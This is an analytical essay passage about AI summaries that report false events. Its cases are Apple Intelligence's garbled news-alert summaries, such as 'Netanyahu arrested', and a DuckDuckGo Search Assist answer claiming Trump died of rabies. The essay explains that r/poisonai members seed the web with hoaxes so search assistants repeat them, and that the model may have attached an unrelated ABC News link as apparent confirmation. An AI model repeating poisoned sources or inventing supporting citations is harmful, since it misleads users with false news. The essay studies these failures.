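Something like this happened in public in the winter of 2024–25, after Apple had added a feature to recent iPhones that condenses a user's missed alerts into one short message. News organisations sent the original alerts, but a language model wrote the condensed version. The model was probably small, since the programmer Willison (2024), in *14th December 2024*, understood it to have about 3 billion parameters and run on the phone itself.

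The best-documented mistakes are those that news organisations found in garbled versions of their own headlines. BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* explains that Littler had won only his semi-final. AI Incident Database's *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* (2024), a copy of an earlier BBC report, covers two more cases. In one, a *New York Times* story about an arrest warrant became "Netanyahu arrested", though the BBC could not verify the screenshot. Fowler (2025), a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, collected others from his own phone.

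| False summary | What the news was | Change story? |
|---|---|---|
| Luke Littler won the world darts championship. | He had won the semi-final. | Doubtful |
| Benjamin Netanyahu has been arrested. | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest. | Yes |
| Rafael Nadal, a "Brazilian tennis player", comes out as gay. | Apparently a story about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a Brazilian player who is gay | Doubtful |
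| Luigi Mangione shot himself. | Unclear; he was the man arrested over the killing of Brian Thompson. | Doubtful |
| Pete Hegseth has been fired. | Unclear | Yes |
| Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio have been confirmed in their Cabinet posts. | Unclear | Yes |
| Donald Trump has endorsed Tim Walz for president. | Unclear | Doubtful |

The words "arrested", "fired" and "confirmed" imply an earlier state, because the person had to be free, employed or awaiting a vote first. "Won" and "endorsed" don't imply one, for the same reason that Murakami's imaginary Nobel Prize was a doubtful case. A more generous coder would count every row as change.

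None of these examples clearly shows a model making up a change with nothing to start from. In the Littler and Netanyahu cases, the model reported a real development as one step further along than it was. In the Nadal case, it seems to have attached the wrong name to a true story but kept the right person's nationality. The Mangione case is harder to classify. Heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence* notes that nobody has established which BBC headline the model was working from, though it may have confused the man accused of a shooting with the victim. Fowler describes the errors about Hegseth, Bondi and Rubio as misrepresentations of several separate *Post* alerts, so they too began with real news.

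The Littler and Netanyahu errors both describe events as further along than they were, as the summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith did. Shortening may be enough to explain this. When the model fits a long headline into a few words, it can easily drop words like "warrant" and "semi-final" that show how far a matter has got. Dropping "warrant" from "arrest warrant for Netanyahu" turns a request for an arrest into an arrest. But an error in the other direction, such as a summary saying Littler had yet to play his semi-final, would look like old news, and probably no one would have taken a screenshot of it. We therefore can't tell from the known cases whether the model made the first kind of error more often than the second.

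They do allow a small comparison with true text, because each message condensed several stories and most of the other lines were correct. The message about Littler also correctly reported that South Korean investigators had called off an attempt to arrest someone. The one about Mangione correctly reported the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad in Syria. Both true lines describe the end of something ongoing. We'd therefore expect a high share of change among the false lines, as in news alerts generally. A few messages are too few to show whether that share was higher than among the true lines.

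The user also hadn't made a claim or asked for evidence, and the model's only task was to shorten existing text. These unfaithful summaries can help explain how a real development turns into a false change, but they aren't fabricated evidence like the museum example. Apple suspended the news summaries in January 2025, shortly after Fowler's report, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

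### A death that people had invented

In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo showed a user a report that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, shortly after his vice president, JD Vance, had died of the same disease. Both men were alive. A death is a clear change, so the case at first looks like a model inventing news.

The answer came from DuckDuckGo's Search Assist. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, the feature looks for relevant web pages, has a language model write a short answer from them, and links to one or two as sources. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) lists the two sources for the rabies answer as a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an ABC News report that had nothing to do with Trump.

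People had written the hoax beforehand. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group with about 45,000 subscribers, post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them, and Vance's death from rabies was one of their favourites. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* quotes a post that begins "Donald Trump has died of a rabies infection on Sunday, June 7, 2026" and gives Vance's dates as 2001 to 2026 and his age as 205. The article on WKNA49 then presented the story as news, including a claim that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had recommended being bitten by Vance to gain superpowers.

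The Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* calls WKNA49 an official news channel, but that is doubtful, and a real broadcaster would be unlikely to run such a piece. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist.

The model therefore copied the death, the date and the cause from its source. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, also partly blames the AI for combining its sources badly and making up connections between them. The most likely example is the ABC News link, which made the answer look as if a major broadcaster had confirmed the story, although the linked report was about someone else who had died of rabies. If the model added that link itself, it fabricated a supporting source, much like the false citations in legal filings, for a story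 of change that someone else had invented.

The wording of the search supports the same conclusion. A screenshot of the answer shows that the user typed "when did trump die of rabies", which presupposes the death. The search results included an article that matched this false premise, so the model would have had to reject both the premise and the article to answer correctly. Nothing in the case suggests that it would have reported a death if someone had simply asked how Trump was.

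The case may show why models repeat some falsehoods more readily than others. The members of r/poisonai also post false claims that involve no change, for example that blue whales are orange. A model's training text contradicts the claim about whales many times over but, as in Slocum and colleagues' study, contains nothing that contradicts a claimed event after the cutoff. A search assistant could then repeat more hoaxes about recent changes than about lasting facts, even if it never invented a change itself and the web contained equal numbers of both. Anyone who collects false answers from chatbots that search the web would need to check each story of change against the pages the chatbot found, or they will count other people's hoaxes as the model's fabrications.
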